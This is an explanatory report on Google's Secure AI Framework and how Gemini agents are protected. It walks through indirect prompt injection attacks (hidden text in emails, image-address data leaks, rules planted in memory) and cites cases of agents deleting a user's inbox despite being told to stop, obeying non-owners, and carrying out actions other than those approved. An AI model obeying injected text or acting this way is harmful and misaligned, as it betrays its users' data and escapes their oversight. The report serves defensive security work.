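# Google's Secure AI Framework and agent security principles, and how Gemini products follow them

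## How AI agents work and why they can be hijacked

Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF), first published in 2023, is guidance on protecting AI systems from attack and misuse. In 2025 Google extended it to AI agents. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. In an AI agent, a language model plans steps and carries them out through tools, which let it take actions such as sending an email, deleting a file or buying something. Google's Gemini models run agents in the Chrome browser, in an assistant that can read people's mail and calendars, and in software for programmers.

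In May 2025, Díaz, Kern and Olive set out Google's position on AI agents in *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents*. Google describes it in the abstract as an "aspirational framework", so it states a direction and does not guarantee anything about a particular product.

### One request, part by part

Suppose a user asks an assistant with access to her mailbox to summarize her new email and reply where needed. Overnight, a colleague has emailed to move Thursday's meeting, a supplier has sent an invoice, and a shop has sent a newsletter.

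The *application* is the window she types into. It gathers her request and context she didn't type, such as the document she has open. *Focus on Agents*, Google's later guide for agents, adds that an agent can start in response to an event as well as a typed command. If she had scheduled the same request for six every morning, the agent would have sent the replies while she slept.

*Perception* converts the speech, images and text that the application has gathered into a form the model can process. At this point, ordinary software still has a record of which words the user typed and which came from elsewhere. Díaz and colleagues want agents to keep the two separate, because a mistake here lets a stranger's words pass as the user's.

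Software then assembles the prompt, the text that the model receives. It includes the *system instructions*, which the developer wrote in advance to define the agent's purpose, tools and limits. It also includes the user's request and any useful information from memory and outside sources.

The *reasoning core* is the model, or several models, that turns this prompt into a plan. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, describes a planner that breaks the task into steps and an actor that executes them. In simple agents, one model does both. Here the plan is to list the new messages, open them, answer the colleague and write the summary. The model only produces text, so to open a message it has to write a tool call, which is a request to run a named function with particular inputs.

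*Orchestration* is the software that picks up the tool call and runs the function with the user's access rights. Some tools only fetch information and others change something in the world; this request needs both. Orchestration also includes memory, which holds facts from earlier sessions, for example that she never takes meetings before ten. Once a tool has run, the software adds the result to the prompt and the model runs again on the longer text. Engineers call this cycle the reasoning loop, and three emails might take six turns.

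*Rendering* formats the final answer for the user's screen, and this step can leak data by itself. Agents often write in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and images. To display an image, an application has to fetch it from a web address. That address can contain private text, which the server's owner then receives. An attacker who controls the agent's output can therefore extract data without the agent sending anything, unless the rendering code removes or checks such addresses.

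### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model receives its prompt as a single sequence of tokens, or word fragments. Developers add labels to mark system instructions, the user's request and tool results. These labels are also tokens, and although training teaches the model to give them weight, nothing enforces them. Díaz and colleagues concede that current models "do not provide rigorous separation between constituent parts of a prompt".

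Older software had a similar problem called SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Parameterised queries largely fixed this by keeping the command separate from the visitor's text, so the database can never interpret that text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models offer no place to apply such a fix, because a model only predicts the next token and does not separate data from instructions. In his example, a candidate adds invisible text to a CV asking for approval, and the recruiter's scoring model may well obey it.

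The old telephone network helps explain why nobody has separated instructions from data. In the 1960s, people made free calls from American pay phones by playing a 2,600 Hz tone into the receiver, because the network carried its control signals on the same path as voices. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) recounts that AT&T could change the tones or keep them secret, but the trick stopped working only when a new standard in the 1980s moved the control signals to a separate channel. Schneier thinks language models cannot make the same change, because their usefulness depends on letting what they read affect what they do. In the mailbox example, the colleague's message asks for a new meeting time, and the user wants the agent to act on that. An agent that took no direction from incoming mail could not reply where needed.

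Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined models' internal activity to find out how much the labels matter. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different labels and trained a simple classifier to tell from that activity which label was used. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the labels. But when they applied it to other text, it responded to style, classifying words that sounded like a user's request as a user's even under a label that marked them as a tool's output. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was weakest to 70% where it was strongest. The method needs access to a model's internals, so applying the finding to closed models such as Gemini is an inference, though a natural one.

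It is less clear whether the flaw is permanent. David C says a complete fix may never come. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, goes further and calls prevention impossible in the general case. One reader replied that the paper behind this claim concerns a different kind of attack and that other designs might do better. The reader has a point. The pessimistic view is well supported for models that take in a single undivided stream of input, as those now sold by Google and its rivals do, but it is unproven for other designs.

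### From a hidden sentence to an unwanted tool call

Attackers exploit the single stream through *indirect prompt injection*. They hide instructions in content that the agent will read, and the model treats them as instructions from its user. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) brought the attack to wide notice by demonstrating it on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on test applications. The hidden instructions arrive in *untrusted content*, which is anything the agent reads that its user did not write or vouch for, including all three messages in the mailbox.

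Suppose the sender of the newsletter has added a sentence in white type on a white background, where the user won't see it, telling any assistant to forward the latest invoice to an outside address. The mail tool returns the newsletter's text without its colours, the software adds that text to the prompt, and the model runs again. If the hidden sentence sounds enough like a request from the user, the model's most likely output is a tool call that forwards the invoice. The orchestration software confirms that the tool exists and that the user is allowed to send mail, then sends the invoice from her account. The agent carries on with its task, sending the colleague a polite answer and showing the user a summary that doesn't mention the forwarding.

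None of the ordinary software in that chain malfunctioned. The agent was what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program that an outsider tricks into using its authority on the outsider's behalf. The attack resulted in both a rogue action and a disclosure of sensitive data, the two risks that Google's guidance for agents focuses on.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested almost exactly this case. A user asks for urgent emails, and a fake marketing message tells the assistant to mark a critical deadline notice as read and leave it out. In a successful attack, the assistant does so and presents an innocent-looking summary. This was one of 41 scenarios in a public competition, where 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models from 2025 and succeeded 8,648 times. Attacks succeeded against every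 model, at rates from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Unlike a stranger sending email, the contestants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to provoke. The organisers therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

Criminals have begun to try the same thing. In October, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Barracuda had found phishing messages meant to manipulate both the human reader and the reader's AI assistant. Indirect attacks still succeed more often than direct ones, even against newer models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that about 0.05% of attacks typed straight into the chat succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 3.77% of those hidden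 in content that an agent processed. The two tests differ, so the ratio is rough, but the gap is large.

The reasoning loop increases the risk. Each turn can bring in more untrusted content, and an early mistake becomes part of the prompt for every later step. Repeated attempts also make an attack more likely to succeed. On a benchmark that Schneier cites, attackers beat Claude Opus 5 on 0.2% of single attempts and 2.0% of the time within fifteen attempts; for GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%. Fifteen independent attempts would have succeeded roughly 3% and 38% of the time. The actual rates are lower, probably because some scenarios resist the attack however often it is repeated. An agent that reads fifteen poisoned web pages in one task gives the attacker something like fifteen tries.

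Memory lets an injected instruction outlast the session in which the agent read it. If the agent condenses a malicious document into a "fact" and stores it, the instruction can come back in a later session about something else, long after the user has deleted the document. Google gives the example of a rule planted through a calendar invitation that opens the front door whenever the user says some unrelated word. Anyone investigating would start with the conversation in which the door opened and find nothing wrong in it.

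### Rules, odds and layers

Defenses against hijacking come in two kinds. The first is the *deterministic control*, a check in ordinary software that always gives the same result for the same input. For the mailbox, one such rule might require the agent to ask the user before sending mail to anyone except the person whose message it is answering. However persuasive the hidden sentence is, the software compares the two addresses and stops the message because they differ. Engineers can test such a rule exhaustively, and Google calls the component that applies these rules a policy engine. The rule is predictable, but its result can still be wrong. It would stop a harmless note to a new client, and it would allow a reply to the newsletter's sender with the invoice details pasted in.

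A *probabilistic* defense makes an attack less likely to succeed but doesn't guarantee that it will fail. Google calls these defenses reasoning-based because they rely on a model's judgment. Developers train the main model on examples of attacks, or have another model look for suspicious text. Such a defense can weigh context in a way that a comparison of addresses cannot, and the best are now very good. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reported no successful attacks on that model across 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample, the true success rate could still be around 2%, and attackers do not choose their attacks at random. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) made the same point in June, after an AI assistant had withstood 6,000 attempts. He said this record did not guarantee that the assistant would withstand another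 thousand, more sophisticated attempts, and that he would not trust such a system with anything irreversible.

Google's own staff say similar things. Google DeepMind acknowledges in *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) that "no model is completely immune", even after special training. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, calls indirect prompt injection "not the kind of technical problem you “solve” and move on".

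If some attacks will get through, the damage they can do matters as much as how likely they are. This is the reason for *least privilege*, the rule that a program or user gets only the permissions its job requires. David C suggests estimating the potential damage by imagining that the attacker controls the agent's tools directly and asking what the worst result would be. An assistant that only summarizes mail doesn't need permission to send it, and without that permission it can't forward the invoice. The second half of the user's request, "reply where needed", makes least privilege hard to apply because the job now requires the tool the attacker wants. The permission can still be narrower than "send anything to anyone". The agent might save drafts for the user to send, or reply only within existing conversations.

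*Defense in depth* means using several safeguards so that one can still work when another fails. In the mailbox example, training might lead the model to ignore the hidden sentence. If it doesn't, the rule about addresses might stop the forwarding, and if the attacker has found a way around that rule, asking the user before sending anything with an attachment might still catch it. The benefit depends on the safeguards failing for different reasons. Two checks that each miss one attack in ten will together miss one in a hundred if their failures are unrelated, but if the wording that fools the model also fools a second model set to watch it, the pair may do hardly better than one alone.

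## The Secure AI Framework and the two risks it names for agents

SAIF began as advice about AI systems in general. Google published it on June 8, 2023, with four dangers in mind: theft of a model, poisoning of its training data, prompt injection, and the extraction of confidential information from the training data. The launch post did not mention agents. It set out six core elements, which an organization can pursue in any order:

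1. Extend existing security protections to AI. Companies already clean and limit what visitors type into web forms to prevent SQL injection, and Google suggested adapting those measures to prompt injection.
2. Include AI in the detection of attacks and the response to them, for example by watching a model's inputs and outputs for anomalies.
3. Automate defenses. An analyst can have a model explain an unfamiliar piece of malware and then draft a rule for detecting it.
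4. Use the same controls everywhere. Google builds protections into Vertex AI, its cloud platform for AI, so that they reach all the applications that customers run there.
5. Keep testing, and feed the results back. An organization that discovers a new kind of attack adds it to the model's training data.
6. Judge an AI system's risks by the business it serves. A system that helps make decisions about healthcare or finance needs heavier protection than one used for marketing.

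Some of these examples come from Google's *Secure AI Framework Approach*, a short guide to applying the elements. Little in the list is specific to AI. Phil Venables, then head of security for Google Cloud, said in Axios' *Google lays out its vision for securing AI* that mature organizations already did many of these things in other departments.

The comparison with SQL injection has held up worst because, for the reasons David C gave, cleaning the input can help against prompt injection but can't fully prevent it. Google still uses the comparison. In *Practical guidance on building with SAIF*, Curry and Chuvakin (2026) called prompt injection "the new SQL injection", though they meant only that attackers find it easy.

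### The map and its fifteen risks

Google launched a website for SAIF in October 2024. *SAIF Risk Assessment* (Adkins and Venables, 2024) announced the site's questionnaire, which turns an organization's answers into a checklist of risks and remedies. Some of the questions already concerned agents. The site also had an interactive map, which is now the main part of SAIF for anyone securing a particular system.

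Google's *SAIF Map* divides AI development into four component areas: data, infrastructure, model and application. The data area includes the collection and filtering of training material, and infrastructure includes the systems that store and run the model. The model area includes the model and the software that checks its inputs and outputs. Agents belong to the application area.

The bottom half of the map covers *model creators*, who train or fine-tune models, and the top half covers *model consumers*, who build products on them. A bank that builds a customer-service agent on Gemini is a consumer. Google is both, since it trains Gemini and puts it into Chrome.

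Google places 15 risks on this map. Google's *Risks* gives a definition of each and names the party that can reduce it:

| Who can reduce the risk | Risks |
|---|---|
| Model creators | Data poisoning (corrupting training data); unauthorized training data; model source tampering (altering a model's code or weights); excessive data handling (keeping or sharing user data beyond what policy allows) |
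| Creators and consumers | Model exfiltration (theft of a model); model deployment tampering; prompt injection; model evasion (small changes to an input that cause a wrong answer, such as stickers on a stop sign); sensitive data disclosure; inferred sensitive data (working out someone's sexual orientation, for example) |
| Model consumers | Denial of service; model reverse engineering (copying a model by collecting its answers); insecure integrated components (flaws in connected software); insecure model output (passing on unchecked output, such as a link to malware); rogue actions |

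The framework makes model consumers alone responsible for rogue actions. This makes some sense, because the company that builds the agent decides which tools it has. But a rogue action often starts when the model confuses data with instructions. The bank in the example can't fix that and can only choose a model that resists attacks better.

Google's *SAIF Risk Map* is a guided tour that shows where each risk enters a system, where people can notice it and where they can reduce it. Prompt injection, for example, enters with the model and shows up during use, in the model and in the software that handles its input. Organizations can reduce it by filtering inputs and outputs and by training and evaluating the model.

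Google's *Controls* names three measures for doing this. *Input validation and sanitization* blocks or restricts hostile requests. *Adversarial training and testing* makes the model harder to fool. *Output validation and sanitization* checks the model's output before it reaches other software or a person.

If all three fail in the mailbox example, the agent forwards the invoice. On its map, Google lists the next safeguards (user approval, limited permissions and logging) under rogue actions and sensitive data disclosure, but not under prompt injection. This classification is defensible, since taking away an agent's permission to send mail doesn't make its model less susceptible to prompt injection. But a developer who looked up only prompt injection would miss the measures that limit the damage when an injection succeeds.

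### SAIF 2.0

On October 6, 2025, Google extended the framework to agents under the name SAIF 2.0. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) lists three new elements: a risk map for agents, security capabilities "rolling out across Google agents", and the donation of SAIF's risk map data to an industry coalition.

The agent map shows one part of the general map in more detail. It lays out the parts of an agent, from the application to the rendering of its answer, and places risks and controls on them. It adds no new risks to the fifteen on the general map. Rogue actions and sensitive data disclosure were already among them, and Google rewrote their entries for agents. The new entry for rogue actions includes attacks on the messages between two agents, which can succeed even when each agent can withstand a direct attack. Google also added one control, agent observability,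 and changed another, least privilege. Least privilege is now the upper limit on an agent's permissions, which should vary within that limit depending on the user's request.

The second element is a promise about Google's own products. According to Kotsovinos and Flynn, the new capabilities would make Google's agents secure by design and apply the principles that agents should have well-defined human controllers, limited powers and observable actions. They did not name a product, feature or date, so an outsider cannot tell from the announcement alone whether Google has kept the promise.

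Google had already donated the data behind its risk map to the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an open-source project it helped to found. The standards consortium OASIS Open announced the donation on September 16 in *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI* (2025). The coalition has more than 40 industry partners, and its sponsors include Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. It publishes the data as the CoSAI Risk Map, which it has committed to keeping up to date and to which anyone can contribute. Google remains a leading sponsor but no longer decides alone what the shared map contains.

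### Seven questions for an agent

For people who want to check an agent of their own, there is Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment*. It asks seven questions:

1. Identity and authorization: does the agent have an identity of its own, with credentials that reach only the data and tools it needs?
2. Observability: does it keep a clear record of its actions, inputs and outputs?
3. User control: can people oversee and govern what it does with critical systems and sensitive data?
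4. Built-in model safety: does its model have safeguards against prompt injection and harmful output?
5. In-tool guardrails: do policies prevent accidental or malicious misuse of data and systems?
6. Input and output screening: does it check requests for attacks and clean its responses to prevent leaks?
7. Testing: have you tested how it handles prompt injection?

For each question there is a short explanation of why the measure helps, except for testing, where the explanation is the question over again.

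The questions are a reasonable way to start a conversation, which is all Google intends, but an honest "yes" can mean very different things. A developer can answer yes to the question about user control if a person approves actions beforehand, or if a person only supervises and can step in. Google sets other thresholds elsewhere. *Controls* calls for the user's approval of any action that alters the user's data or acts on the user's behalf, while Díaz and colleagues require confirmation only for critical or irreversible actions, such as deleting large amounts of data. In the mailbox example, the strictest rule would require the user to approve each reply, and the loosest would let every reply go out while somebody watched.

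### Defining the two risks

Díaz and colleagues define rogue actions as "unintended, harmful, or policy-violating actions" and sensitive data disclosure as "unauthorized revelation of private information". The first definition is very broad because an action has to meet only one of the three conditions. Suppose an employee tells his company's agent to send the client list to his private email account, against company rules. The agent does what he intended, but the action is still rogue because it violates a policy.

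The self-assessment has a narrower definition. A rogue action there is an operation that an agent carries out through tools or programming interfaces and that is not aligned with the user's intent, because of either the model's own error or an attack. Under this definition, the employee's request produces no rogue action, because he got what he wanted. A company's security staff will prefer the broad definition, since they worry about employees like him.

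It is also not always clear whose intentions count. *Google's approach to AI Agents*, a largely favorable review on the Shostack + Friends Blog, raises this problem. The reviewer specializes in threat modeling, the practice of working out in advance how a system could fail or be attacked. Díaz and colleagues use "alignment" to mean that an agent's actions reasonably match the user's intent, whereas Google DeepMind has elsewhere used the word for the developer's intent or society's values. The reviewer asks whose interests Gemini would serve if the travel site Expedia used it to buy him a ticket. If the site built its agent to favor tickets that earn it a higher commission, the agent would be doing what its developer intended but failing its user. That would be a rogue action under the self-assessment's wording, but SAIF's general entry refers only to "unintended actions", so it is unclear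 whether that entry covers this case.

The broad definition has another drawback. Any unauthorized release of private information is also unintended, harmful or against somebody's policy, so if "actions" includes everything an agent does, the second risk disappears into the first. The narrower definition keeps them apart, though they still overlap. Applied to seven cases, it gives these results:

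| Case | Attacker? | Rogue action? | Sensitive data disclosure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent emails a project update to the wrong Mike | No | Yes | Only if the update is private |
| Agent puts a secret in an image address in its answer | Yes | No | Yes |
| Planted rule opens the front door | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agent forwards an invoice to an outsider | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent deletes databases when asked to start a virtual machine | Yes | Yes | No |
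| Agent reveals stored customer data in answer to a question | Yes | No | Yes |
| Agent leaves a deadline notice out of a summary | Yes | No | No |

*How Google secures AI Agents* (Chuvakin, 2025) gives a clear example of each risk. In one, an injected instruction makes an agent destroy data in databases without showing it to anybody. In the other, an agent has kept customer data that it used for reports, and it needs only to answer a malicious user's follow-up question to disclose some of that data.

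### The wrong Mike

A user asks an agent to "email Mike about the project update", and it picks the wrong Mike from the contact list. Díaz and colleagues classify this as a rogue action, even without an attack, because it departs from what the user wanted. If the update contains confidential figures, the agent has also disclosed them to someone with no right to see them. If the update says only that the meeting has moved, the email is still a rogue action but discloses nothing confidential.

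Filtering inputs and training the model to resist injection do not prevent this kind of mistake, because there are no hidden instructions to catch. The agent could avoid it by asking which Mike the user meant. A confirmation box showing the full address might also prevent it, if the user read the address. Such errors may become more serious as agents do more. Díaz and colleagues describe an agent that misreads the buttons on a complicated website and buys something by accident.

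### The image address

The newsletter's hidden sentence could be an instruction to include a picture in the summary, so that the invoice number leaks through the picture's web address. This is a disclosure, but whether it is also a rogue action depends on how the term is defined, because the agent has only produced text and has not called a tool.

A policy engine that inspects tool calls would not catch the picture route, because the agent makes no tool call, so the protection has to be in the code that displays the answer. If the attacker instead persuades the agent to open a web page with the invoice number in its address, the agent does make a tool call, and the leak is also a rogue action. Google mentions both routes in a single sentence about agents that leak data through their tools, so a developer might think that guarding the tools is enough and leave the picture route open.

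### The delayed trigger

Opening the front door because of a rule planted by a calendar invitation is a rogue action under either definition, and researchers have carried out a similar attack on Google's own Gemini assistant. The delay makes this attack hard to handle. When the door opens, the user is present and has herself given the word that triggers the action. Other planted rules take effect after a certain number of interactions, so the action appears to have no cause.

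Some safeguards would miss a malicious instruction saved in the agent's memory. Díaz and colleagues suggest that a policy engine could consider whether the agent has recently processed untrusted data. If the engine checks only the current conversation, it will find nothing but the user's own words. To catch the instruction, the software would have to record where each item in memory came from and keep that record for as long as the item. Requiring the agent to always ask before unlocking a door is simpler and works however old the instruction is.

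### A leak by email

The forwarded invoice is an example of both risks, because "rogue actions" describes what the agent did and "disclosure" describes what an outsider learned. Google's own examples overlap in the same way. Díaz and colleagues illustrate rogue actions with an agent that leaks data after reading a malicious email, then describe leaking data through an agent's actions as a main route to disclosure.

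The overlap hardly matters for choosing safeguards, because Google lists the same three agent controls for both risks. It matters more for counting incidents, where one email could appear twice, and for judging how bad they are. The harm from a rogue action grows with the agent's permissions, and people can often undo it. For example, an administrator with a backup can restore a deleted database. Díaz and colleagues note that the damage from a disclosure is often irreversible. An organization that has to classify the email under one risk would do better to treat it as a disclosure, because it can't undo the recipient's having seen the invoice.

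### Harm that fits neither risk

The last row of the table comes from the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, where one scenario had an assistant hide a deadline notice from its user. Marking the notice as read is a tool call, so that part is a rogue action. But an agent that only left the notice out could still make the user miss her deadline, without performing any unwanted operation or revealing anything. Only the broad definition would cover this, and only if stretched to include what an agent fails to mention. This gap matters for assistants whose main job is to tell people what is in their mail.

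Chuvakin justifies the choice of these two risks by saying they are more likely and more damaging than the others, but gives no figures. In *An Introduction to Google's Approach to AI Agent Security*, a mostly approving review, Willison (2025) praised the framing as clear and concise. He also gave some informal support for the claim about likelihood, writing that data disclosure was the most common harm from prompt injection that he had seen people demonstrate.

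### What kind of document SAIF is

SAIF is voluntary guidance. Google Cloud describes the 2023 version as a "technology-agnostic, conceptual guide". Anyone who takes the self-assessment must first accept that it is for information only and that Google disclaims liability for its use. Google does not collect the answers. It also does not certify anyone as compliant with SAIF, unlike the bodies that issue certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. According to Google's *Why SAIF?*, the framework is a public version of the one the company uses internally, and following it may help an organization meet official standards such as those of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

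Google has published its own account of how its products follow SAIF, but no outside audit. *Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI*, by Grzelak, Olive and Pande, describes how Google expanded its security testing to cover AI, for instance by scanning for more types of vulnerability. *Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud*, by Curry and Beanish, gives the most detailed comparison of SAIF's controls with actual products. It goes through the controls one at a time, separating what Google does from what its customers should consider doing. For example, Vertex AI does not log customers' prompts or the model's responses by default, except to monitor for abuse, so a customer who wants that record has to switch it on. But the paper is for companies that build on Google Cloud, and it explicitly excludes Gemini Enterprise and the Gemini consumer applications.

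By October 2025, Google had paid outside researchers more than $430,000 for reports of AI-related problems, according to Kotsovinos and Flynn, who also announced a dedicated reward program for such reports. A program like this finds individual flaws but can't establish that a product follows a framework.

### The missing white paper, and SAIF in 2026

Díaz and colleagues called their May 2025 paper an introduction and promised a "forthcoming, comprehensive whitepaper" with more technical detail, which Google had apparently not published by early December 2026. The closest document is *Three Layers of Agent Security*, a June 2026 Google DeepMind paper that covers individual agents, systems of several agents and the wider ecosystem. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind treats its own AI agents like rogue employees* reported that the paper is aimed at policymakers, so it is a poor substitute for engineering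 guidance.

SAIF barely changed in 2026. In January Google released the paper by Curry and Beanish, which explains how to apply the existing controls and does not revise them. Curry and Chuvakin, introducing it, highlighted its advice that an agent should pass the user's identity and permissions to each tool it uses, instead of running on an account with broad access, so that it can't reach anything the user couldn't. They still counted 15 risks. In December the list of controls still marked agent observability as "New", 14 months after it was added, and Google's safety site still presented the six elements of 2023.

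The risk map donated to the Coalition for Secure AI now underlies all four of the coalition's lines of technical work, according to its *Addressing What's Next in Securing Enterprise AI*. One of those lines covers secure designs for agents. The coalition's *CoSAI Year 2* lists 2026 publications on the identity and access rights of agents, the protocol that many agents use to connect to tools, and how to divide responsibility for an AI system's security. On the last topic, Shostack + Friends Blog had complained in its review of Google's paper that the paper didn't state clearly enough who has to do what.

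## The first principle, that agents must have well-defined human controllers

The first of Díaz and colleagues' three principles is that every agent must have a well-defined set of human users who control it. The system around the agent must know who those users are, reliably tell their instructions from everything else the agent reads, and get their explicit confirmation before critical or irreversible actions. In his review of the paper, Willison listed only tracking the user and asking for confirmation, leaving out the separation of instructions. Current models can't reliably make that distinction, so confirmation has to compensate.

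### Telling the user's words from a stranger's

Díaz and colleagues call for secure input channels to separate the user's words from everyone else's. The distinction is lost once the software joins everything into one prompt because, as they concede, current models do not rigorously separate a prompt's parts. If the model then calls a tool to forward the invoice, the call does not show whether the user's request or the newsletter's hidden sentence led to it.

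Willison objected that the paper's checklist hides this problem. It asks whether an agent can clearly distinguish trusted input from untrusted input, and he thinks the only correct answer is no. He is right that the model can't. The surrounding software can still apply stricter rules to tool calls after the agent has read untrusted content, but it won't know which calls that content caused, so it will also hold up some that the user wanted.

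*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviews 116 papers and traces every attack they describe on agents' use of tools to one cause, "principal trust inversion". A principal is the person an agent acts for. Chu sorted the papers alone, so another reader might sort them differently.

Attackers can sometimes get an agent to follow their instructions without using hidden text. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents their own email accounts and access to a group chat, then had twenty researchers test them for two weeks. Each agent had an owner with administrative rights, but some agents carried out instructions from people who were not their owners, and people could also pose as an owner. The agents had no restrictions on their tools, so the study shows what can happen when only the model determines whose instructions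 an agent follows.

Asking the user to confirm an action can catch the agent's own mistakes, such as writing to the wrong Mike. Because a model can't reliably recognize its user's instructions, confirmation also lets the user notice that she never asked for the action. Ordinary software has to decide when to ask for confirmation, because a model that obeys a hidden instruction to forward an invoice may also obey one to skip the question. The user has to answer through a button or another channel that text in the prompt can't imitate.

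A written instruction is not enough to keep an agent under human control. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

The question must also be accurate. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research on "approval laundering", in which the system carries out a different action from the one the user approved. It is safest for the software to build the question from the tool call, showing the actual address and attachment, and to run exactly that call if the user agrees.

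### Two thresholds and one afternoon

Google's SAIF control sets a broad threshold for asking the user and the paper sets a narrow one, a difference clearest in the number of prompts each would produce. Díaz and colleagues count large deletions, significant financial transactions, and changes to security settings as critical or irreversible. They also sketch a spending rule under which software asks about purchases between $100 and $500 and blocks anything larger.

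Suppose the assistant makes 34 tool calls in an afternoon. The table shows how many prompts there would be under the SAIF control and under two readings of the paper. The first reading is based on the paper's examples and its spending rule. The second also treats sent mail as irreversible, since nobody can reliably take back an email.

| What the agent does | Tool calls | SAIF control | Paper, by its examples | Paper, if sent mail is irreversible |
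|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads 14 emails and 3 shop pages | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Files 6 newsletters in a folder | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Answers 4 colleagues | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Changes 3 calendar entries | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Saves a summary as a new document | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Buys printer ink for $40 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Buys a train ticket for $180 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Permanently deletes 900 old messages | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
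| **Total** | **34** | **17** | **2** | **6** |

The figure of 17 assumes that the agent can read without prompting the user. Taken literally, the SAIF control's phrase "on the user's behalf" covers everything an agent does, so the user would face 34 prompts. Software could also group similar actions, and asking once about all six newsletters would reduce the 17 prompts to 12.

If the newsletter's hidden sentence makes the agent forward the invoice, the SAIF control gives the user an eighteenth prompt and a chance to spot the strange address, although that prompt arrives among 17 ordinary ones. Going by the paper's examples, she gets no prompt, because forwarding one email is not a mass deletion, a payment or a change to security settings. Díaz and colleagues also suggest a rule for outgoing mail, but it applies after the agent has read data from a known suspicious source, and nobody had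 reason to suspect the newsletter. She would be prompted about the invoice only if "irreversible" includes sent mail, which the paper does not specify.

The examples are therefore too strict for an assistant with a mailbox. The SAIF control catches the attack, but nine of its 17 prompts are about newsletters and calendar entries, where mistakes are quick to undo. Asking only about actions the user can't undo takes six prompts and still covers the invoice. It would miss reversible changes that do harm before anyone notices them, such as a meeting moved to the wrong day.

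### Chrome's confirmations

Chrome's agent, auto browse, opens websites and clicks and types on them for the user. Bloomberg's *Google Chrome's AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026) reported its launch on January 28. Seven weeks earlier, *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) described three situations in which the agent would check with the user.

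Before the agent goes to a site, Chrome checks the address against a list of sensitive sites, such as those of banks or those with medical information, and asks the user for permission if it finds a match. This check is deterministic, but the user would get no prompt for a sensitive site missing from the list, such as that of a small clinic nobody has added.

Chrome also asks the user before it signs in to a site through Google Password Manager. Parker doesn't say whether this check is deterministic, but it should be, because the model can't access the stored passwords directly or sign in with them by itself. The user can grant permanent permission for a site, and the agent then signs in there automatically until she withdraws it.

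Before consequential actions such as purchases, payments and messages, the agent "will try to pause" and either ask permission or leave the last step to the user. Forwarding the invoice from a webmail page is one such action. Parker compares the pause to Chrome's safety classifiers, whose accuracy Google is still improving. The pause therefore relies on a model's judgment and can fail. Díaz and colleagues consider defenses of this kind inadequate on their own for critical or irreversible actions. Chrome also has other protections, including limits on which sites the agent can use and a critic model that vets its actions.

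The check is weaker because actions are harder to recognize on a web page. A mail tool has a function for sending, so a rule can detect when it is called. On a web page, sending and paying are clicks on buttons that each site labels differently, so software has to interpret what a button does.

Google's help page for users, *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, contains a longer list. Gemini "aims to ask" before it sends communications, submits web forms, schedules events or modifies the user's data, and it may hand over to the user to complete a payment, accept terms of service or create an account. Because the list includes changes to the user's data, Chrome comes close to the SAIF control, but Google describes asking as an aim and does not guarantee it. By August 2026, the user also had to review a plan and click a button before a task could start, a step missing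 from the April version of the page. The user remains responsible for what the agent does, including unexpected purchases, and Google calls monitoring the task the most important protection.

Google may ask for even more confirmations. In November, Qué!'s *Google le pone correa a los agentes IA de Chrome* (2026) reported that Google had proposed restricted Chrome sessions in which agents need permission before they navigate, click or run scripts. If every click needed separate permission, buying a train ticket could easily take a dozen confirmations.

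### Agent Identity in Google Cloud

Google's cloud platform has the most developed way of establishing who controls an agent. Cloud programs often run under service accounts, which several programs can share, so a record of a deleted file may not show which program deleted it. When a customer deploys an agent, Google Cloud's Agent Identity gives it a unique name and a digital certificate, which is valid for 24 hours and which Google renews automatically. The agent's access tokens for Google's services work only with this certificate, so a thief who copied a token couldn't use it elsewhere.

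An agent can act on its own authority or on a user's. For example, it can act for a user on GitHub only after she signs in and consents. A component called the auth manager stores the resulting token and lets the company revoke access later. When the agent acts for her, the logs show both its identity and hers.

Google Cloud's *AI Agent Authenticator*, the documentation for a tool that passes users' permissions to agents, warns against letting an assistant serve everyone under its own identity. An employee could trick such an assistant into opening files that the employee has no right to see, making the assistant a "confused deputy". Passing the employee's own permissions to the assistant, as Curry and Chuvakin advise, prevents this.

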